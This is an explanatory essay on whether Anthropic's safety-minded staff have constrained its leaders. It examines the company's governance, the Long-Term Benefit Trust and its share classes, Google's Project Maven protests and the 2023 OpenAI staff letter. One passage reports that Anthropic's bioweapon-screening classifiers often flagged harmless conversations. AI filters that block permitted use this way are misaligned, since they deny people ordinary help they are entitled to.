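# Whether Anthropic's safety-minded staff have constrained its leadership

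## The claim and the company it is tested on

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that develops the Claude models. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded it in 2021. They thought advanced AI could be extremely dangerous and that people who took the danger seriously should be among those building it. The company has recruited people who share that worry ever since. It is now one of the most valuable businesses in the world, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026.

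Some people argue that having safety-minded staff makes a company's decisions safer. Others think it makes little difference or makes matters worse. Anthropic is the natural place to test the argument because no other leading AI company has so deliberately hired people who are concerned about the technology.

### The argument and its opposite

AI researchers distinguish capabilities work, which makes models more powerful, from safety work, which tries to make them controllable and hard to misuse. The two overlap, since a model that follows instructions better is both safer and easier to sell, but most researchers can say which kind they mainly do. The claim concerns risk-aware staff, meaning employees who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and who say this shapes how they work. The claim is most interesting when those employees do capabilities work.

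In the strongest version of the claim, few people know how to train a leading model, and any rival would hire them immediately. If many of them fear the technology, they will notice when a plan looks reckless, because they carry it out. They will object, and if nobody listens they can slow down or leave with little to lose. A chief executive who knows this has to consider how staff will react before he decides anything, much as he considers a regulator or a large customer. Usually no confrontation follows, because he drops the risky option before most people have heard of it.

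The political scientist Carl Friedrich described that last mechanism in the 1930s as the rule of anticipated reactions. It makes the claim hard to test, because a staff that never protests may be powerless or may be so influential that it doesn't need to. "Constraint" therefore also needs a fairly strict meaning. Staff constrain a decision only if it would have gone differently had they not held their views, or had leaders not expected to hear them. If a chief executive shares his employees' fears and would have been cautious anyway, the employees have not constrained him.

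Several conditions must hold for the mechanism to work. Staff must learn about a decision while leaders can still change it, and enough of them must agree that it is dangerous. They must also care more about the danger than about their pay, their colleagues and their enjoyment of the research. And leaders must believe all this, or the threat won't affect their decisions.

Critics draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. They argue that people who fear AI are often very good at building it, so Anthropic gets their labour, and their presence reassures customers, officials and future recruits. These employees joined because they would rather Anthropic build AI than someone careless. The same reasoning can be used to answer any later objection, since someone careless would take the lead if Anthropic slowed down alone, so critics think that employees' fear of AI makes them easier to enlist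 in a race. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants a "race to the top on safety", in which firms compete to be careful.

Both sides could be partly right, since staff might win some delays and safeguards inside a company whose existence speeds up the whole field. So evidence that staff constrained the leadership would not settle whether a worried researcher does good by joining. The case for joining would suffer more from evidence that they never did, because that would remove one of the main reasons such people give for taking the job.

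### Voice and exit

The standard terms for this come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse, its members can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. A complaint carries more weight if the person making it could plausibly leave, but someone who can leave easily may not bother to complain.

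Hirschman asked why the Nigerian railways stayed bad even though trucks were taking their customers. He argued that the customers who cared most about quality switched first, so managers lost the people who would have complained, while public money made up for some of the lost revenue. He also worried about dissenters who stay. Drawing on accounts of officials in the Johnson administration who doubted the Vietnam War, he observed that a known doubter becomes predictable and colleagues learn to discount him. If the most alarmed researchers at an AI company resign, those who remain are less alarmed on average, and if they stay, leaders may get used to them.

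Anthropic's founders had themselves tried both at OpenAI. The fullest account of the split is a 2026 article by two Wall Street Journal reporters, Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, which the Greek newspaper To Vima carried. They interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to the leaders, so many of their sources favor one side. They report that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, considered quitting OpenAI in about 2017, when his colleague Greg Brockman suggested selling advanced AI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, including Russia and China. Nothing came of the idea, but Hagey and Jin do not say that Amodei's objection was the reason.

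After that Amodei bargained with OpenAI's leaders. In 2018 he agreed to stay if Sam Altman, who had stepped in to lead the company, promised that Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, would not be in charge. Later Amodei's sister Daniela, who was co-leading the language-model project, offered to step down rather than let Brockman join it, and Altman and Brockman backed down. In 2019 Dario asked to become vice president of research and got the title. When he was about to leave at the end of 2020, Altman went to his house to ask him to stay. Dario wanted to report directly to the board and refused to work with Brockman. Within weeks he, Daniela and nearly a dozen colleagues had left.

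This history supports the first half of the claim fairly well, since a scarce researcher who might leave was able to win repeated concessions from a chief executive. But the concessions that Hagey and Jin describe concerned rank and who worked with whom, and none changed what OpenAI trained or released. When the group left, it founded a second company building the same technology. Several former employees told Nolan that the group left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a technology. Some added that personal conflict between Altman and Amodei played a part. In a long memo written during his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei contrasted "market" companies with "public-good" companies and put the ideal mix at 75% public good and 25% market.

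### From 85 people to more than 5,000

Nolan reports that most early employees came from the AI safety community. Many came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and came to rank AI among the most neglected dangers. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. Roose and Newton (2026), in *Machine Gods*, describe a cramped office of fewer than 200 people who obsessed over safety and treated business as an afterthought.

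The company then grew very fast. Pasricha, in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, put its headcount at 85 at the start of 2023 and 300 later that year. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends 40% of his time on culture*, gave 2,500 in June 2026, though the article updates one from February, so the number may date from then. Nolan reported more than 5,000 employees by late November. At least half of them had therefore joined after the count of 2,500, when Anthropic was already a large company.

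Size matters for the claim because a resignation gives staff less leverage in a larger company. Ten departures would have removed more than a tenth of the company in January 2023, but only about one employee in 500 in November 2026. That comparison probably exaggerates the loss of leverage, since most employees of a large software company do not train models and the people who do are still hard to replace. This suggests that any remaining leverage now belongs to a small part of the workforce. Three former employees and two others familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic has at times struggled to maintain its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

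Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Amodei said in February he spends a third of his time, maybe 40%, on Anthropic's culture. One would expect that of a chief executive who cannot risk losing his staff's trust, but also of one who is good at keeping their support whatever he decides.

Anthropic then went public, closing its offering on 20 November after selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in total (Anthropic, 2026). Its market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day's trading and later fell towards $1 trillion. At the opening ceremony, Amodei spoke of "an obsession with safety" that had been there from the start (NPR, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026). After a listing, staff who can sell their shares can more easily afford to resign on principle, while those still waiting to receive valuable stock have a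 stronger reason to keep quiet.

### Who formally decides

Amodei runs Anthropic as chief executive, under a board of directors. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' profits against the interests of the people the company affects and a stated public purpose. That purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

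Anthropic has a further rulebook for dangerous capabilities, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which it adopted voluntarily in 2023. The policy ties the safeguards the company must have in place to what a model can do, in tiers called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic rewrote it in February 2026 and dropped a central pledge. A Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the policy. In October 2024 Anthropic gave that post to Jared Kaplan, who took over from Sam McCandlish. Both are co-founders, so Kaplan was part of the leadership he was charged with holding to the policy. Under the version then in force, the officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough to proceed.

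Power over the executives depends on who elects the board. Since 2023, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees, has held part of the power to elect it. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the arrangements insulate trustees from any financial interest in the company. The trustees hold a special share, Class T, that let them elect a few directors at first and a majority later, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

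The Trust can appoint a majority of Anthropic's board, but its appointees have not always held one. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the board as it stood on 7 October. The trustees had the right to fill four of its seven seats but had filled three, because one of their directors had resigned in May and they had not replaced him. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and an investors' representative held the other three. The chief executive has the casting vote in a tie, unless he has a conflict of interest. So for about five months, the Trust's directors could not have outvoted the rest if the board had split along those lines.

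The listing added a layer to Anthropic's corporate structure. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, sets out five classes of stock. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains how they fit together.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
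| A | Public investors, co-founders | One vote per share, never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F | One share, held by a company the co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote, including the directors whom the Trust does not choose | No |
| T | One share, held by the Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" | No |
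| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow the split among Class A holders. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at Anthropic for 90 days. After that, the Trust would be the main power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. In October, the four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist.

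Sources disagree about how far the trustees can intervene. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German-language version of a Wall Street Journal report, says the Trust can stop company decisions. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus expressly denies trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. The most likely way to reconcile these accounts is that trustees act through the directors they pick. loops notes that Anthropic must warn the trustees before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which would give those directors time to act. A former employee quoted in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) did not believe the Trust "has any meaningful power".

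Ordinary employees have the least power here, but they have some. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), a Reuters story relaying a report in The Information, described a planned class of employee stock that would break ties on some corporate issues. That became Class E. Its most important use, according to Mowshowitz, is that founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. (Before the listing, a supermajority of investors apparently had the power to end the Trust, according to Fortune (2026).) If the founders need employees' votes to overrule the Trust, then employees hold a veto over one way of removing the main outside check on the founders. They could use that veto to protect the Trust, or they could join the founders in overriding it, for instance if trustees tried to impose a pause that most of the staff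 thought was foolish or would ruin the value of their shares.

Class E's powers do not extend much further. Stockholders elect directors and approve things like mergers and charter changes, but they do not normally vote on whether to train a model, when to release it or what the RSP requires. Employees who own Class A shares gain little influence from them, since the founders' 50.1% decides the general vote whenever the founders agree. An Anthropic researcher who thinks next month's training run is too dangerous cannot vote against it, so she has to persuade the people who decide or make them worry about losing her.

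## How an outsider can tell whether staff changed a decision

Researchers mostly try to persuade or worry Anthropic's leaders in private meetings and messages, so outsiders see little beyond the decision and an occasional objection. Nobody can observe what the same leaders would have chosen if their staff had been less concerned about safety, so the evidence is always indirect, though some of it is much better than the rest.

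### What counts as constraint

The comparison changes the staff's views and holds everything else fixed, so it doesn't matter how staff get their way. An employee who changes the chief executive's mind with a good argument has constrained him as much as one who threatens to quit. Political scientists often define power more narrowly. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that one party has power over another only if the two disagree and the other gives way for fear of losing something he values more. Where no threat lay behind the change, they called it influence. Both power and influence count as constraint here, because the claim about Anthropic is that worried staff make its decisions safer by whatever means. But the two sides must still disagree.

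An outsider can easily mistake agreement for constraint, since Dario Amodei left OpenAI with fears of his own and might delay a model without any prompting. The best guide is what leaders said or wrote before staff weighed in. If he proposed the delay himself, staff probably didn't cause it, unless he proposed it because he knew they would ask for it.

Staff and leaders may also agree because the leaders persuaded the staff. Suppose a chief executive announces a risky plan and explains it at a company meeting, and within a week most employees are defending it. An outsider who interviews them a month later will find everyone in agreement and won't be able to tell who changed their mind. Only documents from before the announcement can settle that.

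Leaders and staff may agree because the leaders hired people who share their views, in which case a survey of employees mainly measures whom the company chose to hire. But people hired for their views tend to keep them when their employer's views change. A founder who hires people who would object to a reckless release isn't constrained by them at the time, but will find it harder to order such a release five years later. So the most informative decisions are those where the leaders seem to have changed their minds and much of the staff has not.

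### Influence that leaves no trace

Visible protest is a poor measure of influence under Carl Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions, the subject of a chapter in *Man and His Government* (1963).

Staff can change a decision without protesting if a leader anticipates their objections. Suppose a chief executive wants to release a model in March but expects thirty of the people testing it to object, including two he could not replace. He tells the product team to plan for June. No memo mentions the staff, and if a journalist asks, he says the model wasn't ready, which he may believe. Suppose the chief executive of a second company thinks less about his staff, announces a March release, and moves it to April after the testers protest. Only the second company has a visible protest and concession, but its staff delayed the release by one month, while the first company's staff caused a three-month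 delay without knowing it. A count of protests and reversals is therefore partly a measure of how often leaders misjudge their employees.

A leader who foresees resistance may also keep the plan but hide it, or arrange things so that a later protest cannot undo it. Project Nimbus is a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to the Israeli government. According to Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, the contract bars both companies from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular government bodies. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) adds that the contract also prevents them from halting services because of boycott pressure. Employees of both companies have protested for years, but under those terms their managers could not easily give in.

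Staff also anticipate reactions, and may say nothing if they expect a manager to ignore an objection or hold it against them at promotion time. Bachrach and Baratz call it a "nondecision" when powerful people keep a grievance from ever coming up for decision.

Records sometimes reveal more about a decision than the official explanation. On 11 February 2026 Google told the US government it was leaving a $100 million prize contest for drone-swarm control technology, although its entry had been among the successful ones. The official reason was a lack of "resourcing", as The Next Web reported. Eleven weeks later, Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cited records showing that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review. Until then, outsiders had no way to know that anyone had raised an ethical concern. The review alone doesn't show whether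 the reviewers were worried about the staff, the press or the drone swarms themselves.

### Google and Project Maven

The best-known case of technology workers changing a company's decision concerns Google's 2017 contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to help analysts work through drone footage. Google signed the 18-month contract that September through an intermediary, ECS Federal, on terms that prevented either side from issuing a press release without the other's consent. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes executives' emails from that month. Fei-Fei Li, the head scientist at Google Cloud, warned that the deal was "red meat to the media". Aileen Black, from the defence sales team, thought the news would get out eventually and suggested that Google announce it first. Although the executives expected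 a reaction, mostly from the press, Google kept the contract and did not announce it.

Reporters revealed the contract in March 2018. By April more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel it. Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, promised that the company would write ethical principles before taking on more such work, according to Fortune (2018). The letter eventually had more than 4,000 signatures, and about a dozen people resigned. Bloomberg's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reported that Greene told her division on 1 June that there would be no follow-on contract. Google published its AI principles that month, including a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. In October it stopped bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years.

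Google gave up a lot of potential revenue. Greene had told employees that Maven was worth only $9 million, but in the leaked emails Black put Google's share at $15 million over 18 months and expected the programme's budget to reach $250 million a year.

The timing of Google's decision not to renew its Maven contract and what insiders told reporters are both consistent with staff having caused it. Wakabayashi and Shane (2018), in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees*, wrote that the company was hoping to head off a rebellion by employees. Greene reportedly told her staff that Google would not choose Maven again because the backlash had been terrible for the company (Gizmodo, quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract*, 2018).

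But "backlash" covers more than employees. More than 700 academics had also signed a letter against the contract, as The Intercept (2018) noted, and the press had published the leaked emails the day before Greene spoke. Staff were partly behind the press campaign, though, which weakens these rival explanations. A research summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* describes workers leaking information about Maven to journalists, then signing the employee letter once stories appeared. If nobody at Google had objected to the contract, the story might not have come out when it did.

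Maven is a fairly strong case, with limits. The letter's signers had asked Google to cancel the contract, but Google worked on it until it ran out in March 2019. The signers were also a small minority, about one in twenty of the roughly 85,000 people then employed by Alphabet, Google's parent company.

The other campaigns of that period had mixed results. A one-day walkout by 20,000 employees and contractors over sexual harassment helped end forced arbitration for full-time staff, and Haydn Belfield counts it as a success in *Activism by the AI Community* (2020). Campaigns against work for the US immigration agencies had no clear result when Belfield wrote. Two employees who opposed a planned censored search engine for China complained that objecting to one project at a time was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

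Google removed its weapons pledge in February 2025. In April 2026 employees tried again, this time against a deal to let the Pentagon use Gemini models on classified networks. More than 600, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a letter to Pichai, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They released it on 27 April. Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. the same day, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

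In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven and shares the reporter's surname, explained what had changed in eight years. Layoffs had made staff easier to replace, and organising was harder because Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Google could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms. An anonymous Google DeepMind researcher added that many colleagues didn't know about the deal because the company had never clearly told them it was negotiating one. That would be a second case of Google's leaders expecting trouble and keeping quiet, although the researcher could only guess at their motives.

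The 2018 protest still had some effect years later. In March 2026 the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a contract under staff pressure before and might do so again. Outsiders rarely see an anticipated reaction like this, and they know of this one only because the officials talked to reporters. Alex Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), a memoir of a failed campaign against the deal, quotes the Times passage at length.

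### The OpenAI staff letter

OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November 2023. By Monday about 500 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft, the company's biggest investor, unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. By the end of that day 747 of 770 (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The remaining directors held out at first, but agreed on Tuesday to rehire Altman.

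No other staff at a leading AI company has shown so much power so quickly. This case also differs from Maven in almost every way that matters for Anthropic.

The employees had a large financial stake in the result. They were selling shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Fortune (2023) judged that the sale was almost certain to fall through without Altman. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*, relaying Business Insider's reporting, quotes one employee who thought Altman "not the best CEO" but pointed to the millions of dollars at stake. A former employee called the threat to join Microsoft "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". Others felt pressure to sign, according to Wccftech, which drew on the same reporting. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had helped remove Altman and then signed the letter. He testified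 in court in May 2026 that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Fortune (2026). So the 97% is good evidence of what the staff wanted the board to do, but poor evidence of what they thought of Altman or of AI risk.

The employees also had powerful allies. Investors were trying to bring Altman back over the same few days, and South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that Microsoft had signalled it would not object. The board might have given way to the investors alone. That seems less likely than most rival explanations, because investors had no vote on the board and a staff walkout would have emptied the company. But the staff's threat to leave was believable because Microsoft was willing to hire them all.

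Most important, OpenAI's staff used their power to rescue a chief executive from the board that was supposed to oversee him. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, testified that they did so because of a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to board oversight. The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI hired to review the episode, also found that the cause was a loss of trust, not concerns about safety or the pace of development. The employees therefore constrained the board rather than management. This should worry anyone who wants staff to act as a check on management, particularly at Anthropic, where Class E stock gives employees a formal part in overruling the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

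WilmerHale also found that the old board "did not anticipate" that firing Altman would destabilise the company, so Friedrich's rule did not operate. If the directors had foreseen the 747 signatures, they might have kept Altman or spent a month preparing the staff for his departure, and outsiders would not have learned how much OpenAI's employees could do.

### Five questions to ask of a decision

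An outsider can ask the same five questions about any disputed decision, including Anthropic's choices about Gulf investment, the Responsible Scaling Policy, release dates and the training delay of late 2026. The table gives rough answers for the two older cases.

| Question | What a "yes" helps to rule out | Project Maven, 2018 | OpenAI letter, 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did staff object on record before the decision? | Leaders persuaded staff afterwards | Yes. Letter in April, decision in June | Yes. Letter on Monday, reinstatement on Tuesday |
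| Did the decision move the way staff wanted? | Staff spoke up and leaders ignored them | Mostly. No renewal, but work went on until March 2019 | Yes |
| Did it cost the company something? | Leaders wanted it for business reasons | Yes. Google gave up a growing line of business | No. It protected the $86 billion share sale |
| Is every rival cause too weak to explain it alone? | Press, investors or officials forced it | Probably. Staff leaks fed the press campaign | Doubtful. Investors wanted the same thing |
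| Did firms with less worried staff choose differently? | The whole market moved the same way | Unclear. Amazon also competed for Maven | No comparable case |

Asking whether a decision hurt the company's business is useful, but the answer is easy to overrate. If the decision did hurt the business, it wasn't a business decision presented as a concession to staff. Leaders may still have shared the staff's fears and accepted the loss out of their own caution.

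The main difficulty is usually ruling out other causes. After OpenAI signed its own Pentagon deal in 2026, employees dissented, at least one senior employee resigned and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman then apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it, Nolan reports. Staff pressure may have caused this, but losing customers was also reason enough for the company to apologise.

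Comparing firms has a different weakness, because firms differ in much more than their staff. OpenAI, xAI and Google accepted the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful" use of their models, and Anthropic refused. One would expect this if worried employees restrain their leaders, but also if Anthropic's chief executive disliked the terms himself. Comparing one company with itself over time avoids some of this problem, but the two Google cases show how much else can change in eight years.

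An outsider can also use the questions to show that staff did not constrain the leaders on a decision. This is clear if staff objected on record, early enough to matter, and the leaders went ahead without changing their plan. The evidence is rarely that clear, since the plan that went ahead may be milder than the one the leaders first had in mind. But it is easier to establish that staff failed to constrain the leaders than that they succeeded, because showing failure doesn't depend on guessing what the leaders would have done otherwise.

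### How much each kind of evidence is worth

A calculation shows how differently these pieces of evidence should change an outsider's opinion. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates for Anthropic or anyone else.

An outsider who starts with a 0.30 probability that staff constrain a company's major safety decisions can use Bayes' rule to revise it after seeing a piece of evidence. The outsider multiplies 0.30 by the probability of seeing the evidence if staff do constrain the company, and 0.70 by the probability of seeing it if they don't. The new estimate is the first product divided by the sum of the two.

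A company with influential staff might delay a given model's release with probability 0.6, and a company without them with probability 0.4, since firms also delay models because of bugs, shortages of computing power or a rival's launch. If the probability that staff are influential starts at 0.30, a delay raises it to 0.39, which is (0.30 × 0.6) / (0.30 × 0.6 + 0.70 × 0.4). The table gives the same calculation for other evidence, starting from 0.30 each time.

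| What the outsider sees | Probability if staff constrain | Probability if they do not | New estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A release delay | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| A documented reversal after staff objected | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.81 |
| No reversal, if every reversal becomes public | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.26 |
| No reversal, if one in ten becomes public | 0.98 | 0.998 | 0.296 |

A delay is weak evidence that staff changed a decision because delays are common whether or not a company's leaders listen to staff. A documented reversal is strong evidence because it would be rare at a company whose leaders don't listen, even though it is also fairly uncommon at one whose leaders do. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the probabilities of the event at these two kinds of company, which is 1.5 for a delay and 10 for a reversal.

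The last two rows show the estimate when outsiders hear of no reversals. If they always heard about reversals, hearing of none should lower the estimate a little, to 0.26. If they hear about only one in ten, hearing of none should barely change it. Secrecy does not weaken the evidence from a reversal that does become public, as long as reversals are hidden equally often at both kinds of company. The probabilities become 0.02 and 0.002, but the ratio is still 10, so the estimate is still 0.81.

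The result for the reversal depends heavily on the 0.02, the assumed probability that an unresponsive company produces an apparent reversal. Such companies might stage concessions by announcing a harsh plan and then retreating to the one they always intended. If that raises the probability to 0.1, the estimate rises only to 0.46. The 0.2 may also be too high, because influential staff rarely need to force a reversal if their leaders have already allowed for their reactions. If it is really 0.05 and the 0.02 is unchanged, the estimate is 0.52.

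An outsider should also avoid counting one event twice. If the reversal was itself a delay, it is a single piece of evidence, and multiplying by both ratios would overstate its strength.

### Whose account to believe

Nearly everyone who describes these disputes has a stake in them. Their accounts can still be useful, but the bias depends on the kind of source.

People choose which documents to leak, usually to embarrass someone, so leaks contain more fights than quiet agreements. The documents can still be excellent evidence, because their writers didn't expect outsiders to read them. Nobody at Google would have volunteered that the sales team's emails gave much larger figures than the $9 million Greene mentioned to employees. Leaks are most useful for establishing dates and sums of money, and they are the most likely way for an objection made before a decision to become public.

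Official statements tend to give the least awkward true reason, or something close to it. "Resourcing" may well have been part of why Google left the drone contest. OpenAI's account of the WilmerHale review comes from the board that replaced the one that fired Altman, and it ends by expressing full confidence in him. It is more believable on points that don't help the new board, or that the other side confirms, such as the loss of trust, which Toner also described in her testimony. Companies sometimes also have a reason to exaggerate staff influence. Anthropic recruits people by promising that their concerns count, so it gains from stories in which an objection worked.

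Memoirs have a different problem because the author is a central participant in the story. Turner spent months trying to stop Google's classified deal. He gathered about 250 signatures on a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight that reached DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. He gives detailed dates and documents, and he has little to gain from describing a campaign that failed. He is less reliable about what other people did in private. He infers from the weak contract that Dean probably never threatened to leave, but Dean could have made the threat and failed to get better terms. Turner also mentions an unnamed senior person who worked hard to stop the deal, but he could not have known how many others did the same. In August 2026, weeks after the memoir came out, he added that Dean had left Google and that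 no public information tied Dean's departure to the Pentagon.

A collection of resignation letters will make staff look weaker than they are, because the letters come from people who lost the argument and those who win generally stay. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned from Google DeepMind in October 2026 over its military contracts. Breese credits her with helping to force Google to back down on gagging former staff, which is a real change but not a change to the contracts she resigned over. Some people who leave cannot speak freely because companies have used non-disparagement terms. OpenAI's terms put departing employees' vested shares at risk, according to Fortune (2024).

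Employees' comments on internet forums are the hardest to weigh. In *Why did OpenAI employees sign*, a discussion on LessWrong, one commenter compared the staff letter to a communist election with 99% approval and suggested that nobody wanted to be among the few who hadn't signed. The commenter admitted to having no data, so the guess was only something to check, though it turned out to be partly right, since some employees told Business Insider that they felt pressure to sign. Comments by people who say where they work are worth more, but these people know that colleagues and managers may be reading. Their criticism of the company deserves some weight because it is risky to make, but an outsider learns less from their praise, because a happy employee and a cautious one would write much the same thing.

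## Hiring for the mission: internal check or echo chamber

Anthropic hires people partly because they agree with its stated purpose of making AI safe. Whether they will restrain the leadership or go along with it depends on exactly what they agreed to.

### The culture interview

Candidates for every job go through a culture interview. Meyer's *Mission as Management*, a blog post that draws on a profile in *Time* magazine, says that only employees with at least 30 days at the company and several stages of training may conduct it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that interviewers ask candidates to describe a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it.

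In *Time*'s version of the best-known question, which Meyer repeats, the interviewer asks whether candidates would accept losing the value of their stock if Anthropic held back models because it couldn't guarantee their safety. An applicant described a harsher version to Axios, in which the company gives up its AI ambitions altogether for safety reasons and the stock goes to zero. Others remember only a general question about safety decisions that might hurt revenue. A former employee said Anthropic suggests questions to interviewers without fully scripting them, which probably accounts for the differences.

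Accounts also differ on when Anthropic began asking the stock question. Two former employees told Axios that the interview did not previously include it, while posts on Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, show candidates getting it in 2025. Daniela Amodei has said that Anthropic has held a culture interview "since day one". These accounts are consistent if the company added the question to an existing interview once its shares had become valuable.

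The question is easy to answer dishonestly. Anyone who reads the news can prepare for it, and a candidate who says yes gives up nothing that day. One candidate wrote on Blind that they had told the interviewer a fall to zero would not make them happy, and that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". The reward for passing is also large. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that Anthropic was offering staff software engineers base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 in August 2026, and that some candidates were paying more than $4,000 for private coaching. So the interview is probably better at deterring people who dislike the mission than at identifying people who don't care about it.

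All seven co-founders have made a more expensive promise, to give away 80% of their wealth. This makes greed a less convincing explanation of their choices, but it doesn't make them indifferent to the share price, because someone who expects to do a lot of good with the money has an unselfish reason to want more of it.

### The case for an internal check

The argument that such recruits act as a check on leaders assumes that they really fear the technology, and the evidence for that is good. The journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus spent months reporting on Anthropic for *The New Yorker*. In a radio interview, Fresh Air's *Do the people building the AI chatbot Claude understand what they've created?* (2026), he said that almost everyone there felt the company and the industry were moving too quickly. Press officers escorted him, so he may have met mostly people Anthropic was happy to put forward.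 But those people had no obvious reason to exaggerate their worry about its speed.

Recruits must also notice particular dangers in their work. In 2025 researchers became concerned that the Claude 4 models they were developing might be especially good at helping people make bioweapons. Anthropic built classifiers, AI filters that flag dangerous conversations. These were expensive to run and often flagged harmless conversations, and the finance team complained that the cost was reducing margins. *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic’s Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley*, a profile from the summer of 2026, cites a source who said Amodei insisted on keeping them. This episode shows that the researchers noticed a risk and that Anthropic spent money on it, but it is weaker evidence that they constrained anyone, because Amodei took their side against the finance team and might have wanted the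 classifiers anyway.

For hiring to work as an internal check, recruits also have to speak up. Employees can argue with Amodei on Slack, the company's internal messaging system, and he reportedly answers them as a peer. Some have gone public. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning in September 2026, Fortune (2026) described employees of the AI companies as "breaking ranks".

The last premise, that they are hard to replace, is harder to judge. According to Meyer, Anthropic keeps about 80% of its staff and has offer acceptance rates close to 95% for some roles, so few people leave and plenty of others want to join. Applicants pay for coaching, which suggests the company can replace an ordinary software engineer without much trouble. People who know how to run the largest training runs are scarcer, but AI is taking over some of their work too. One Anthropic engineer told Lewis-Kraus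 that the share of code he wrote himself had fallen from 100% to zero in six months. So the group that is hard to replace is probably shrinking.

Even if all four premises hold, Anthropic's leaders could still go unchecked, because staff who fear AI, notice its risks and speak their minds may agree with the leaders' plan.

### The case for an echo chamber

Anthropic's leaders justify building a technology they fear by arguing that powerful AI is coming whether or not the company takes part, and that a careful company can set standards others will follow, but only if its models are among the best. People who reject this argument have little reason to apply. The argument also justifies, for those who accept it, many of the choices an internal check ought to stop, such as a larger training run or a looser safety rule. This is why critics think that fear of AI makes employees easier to enlist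 in a race.

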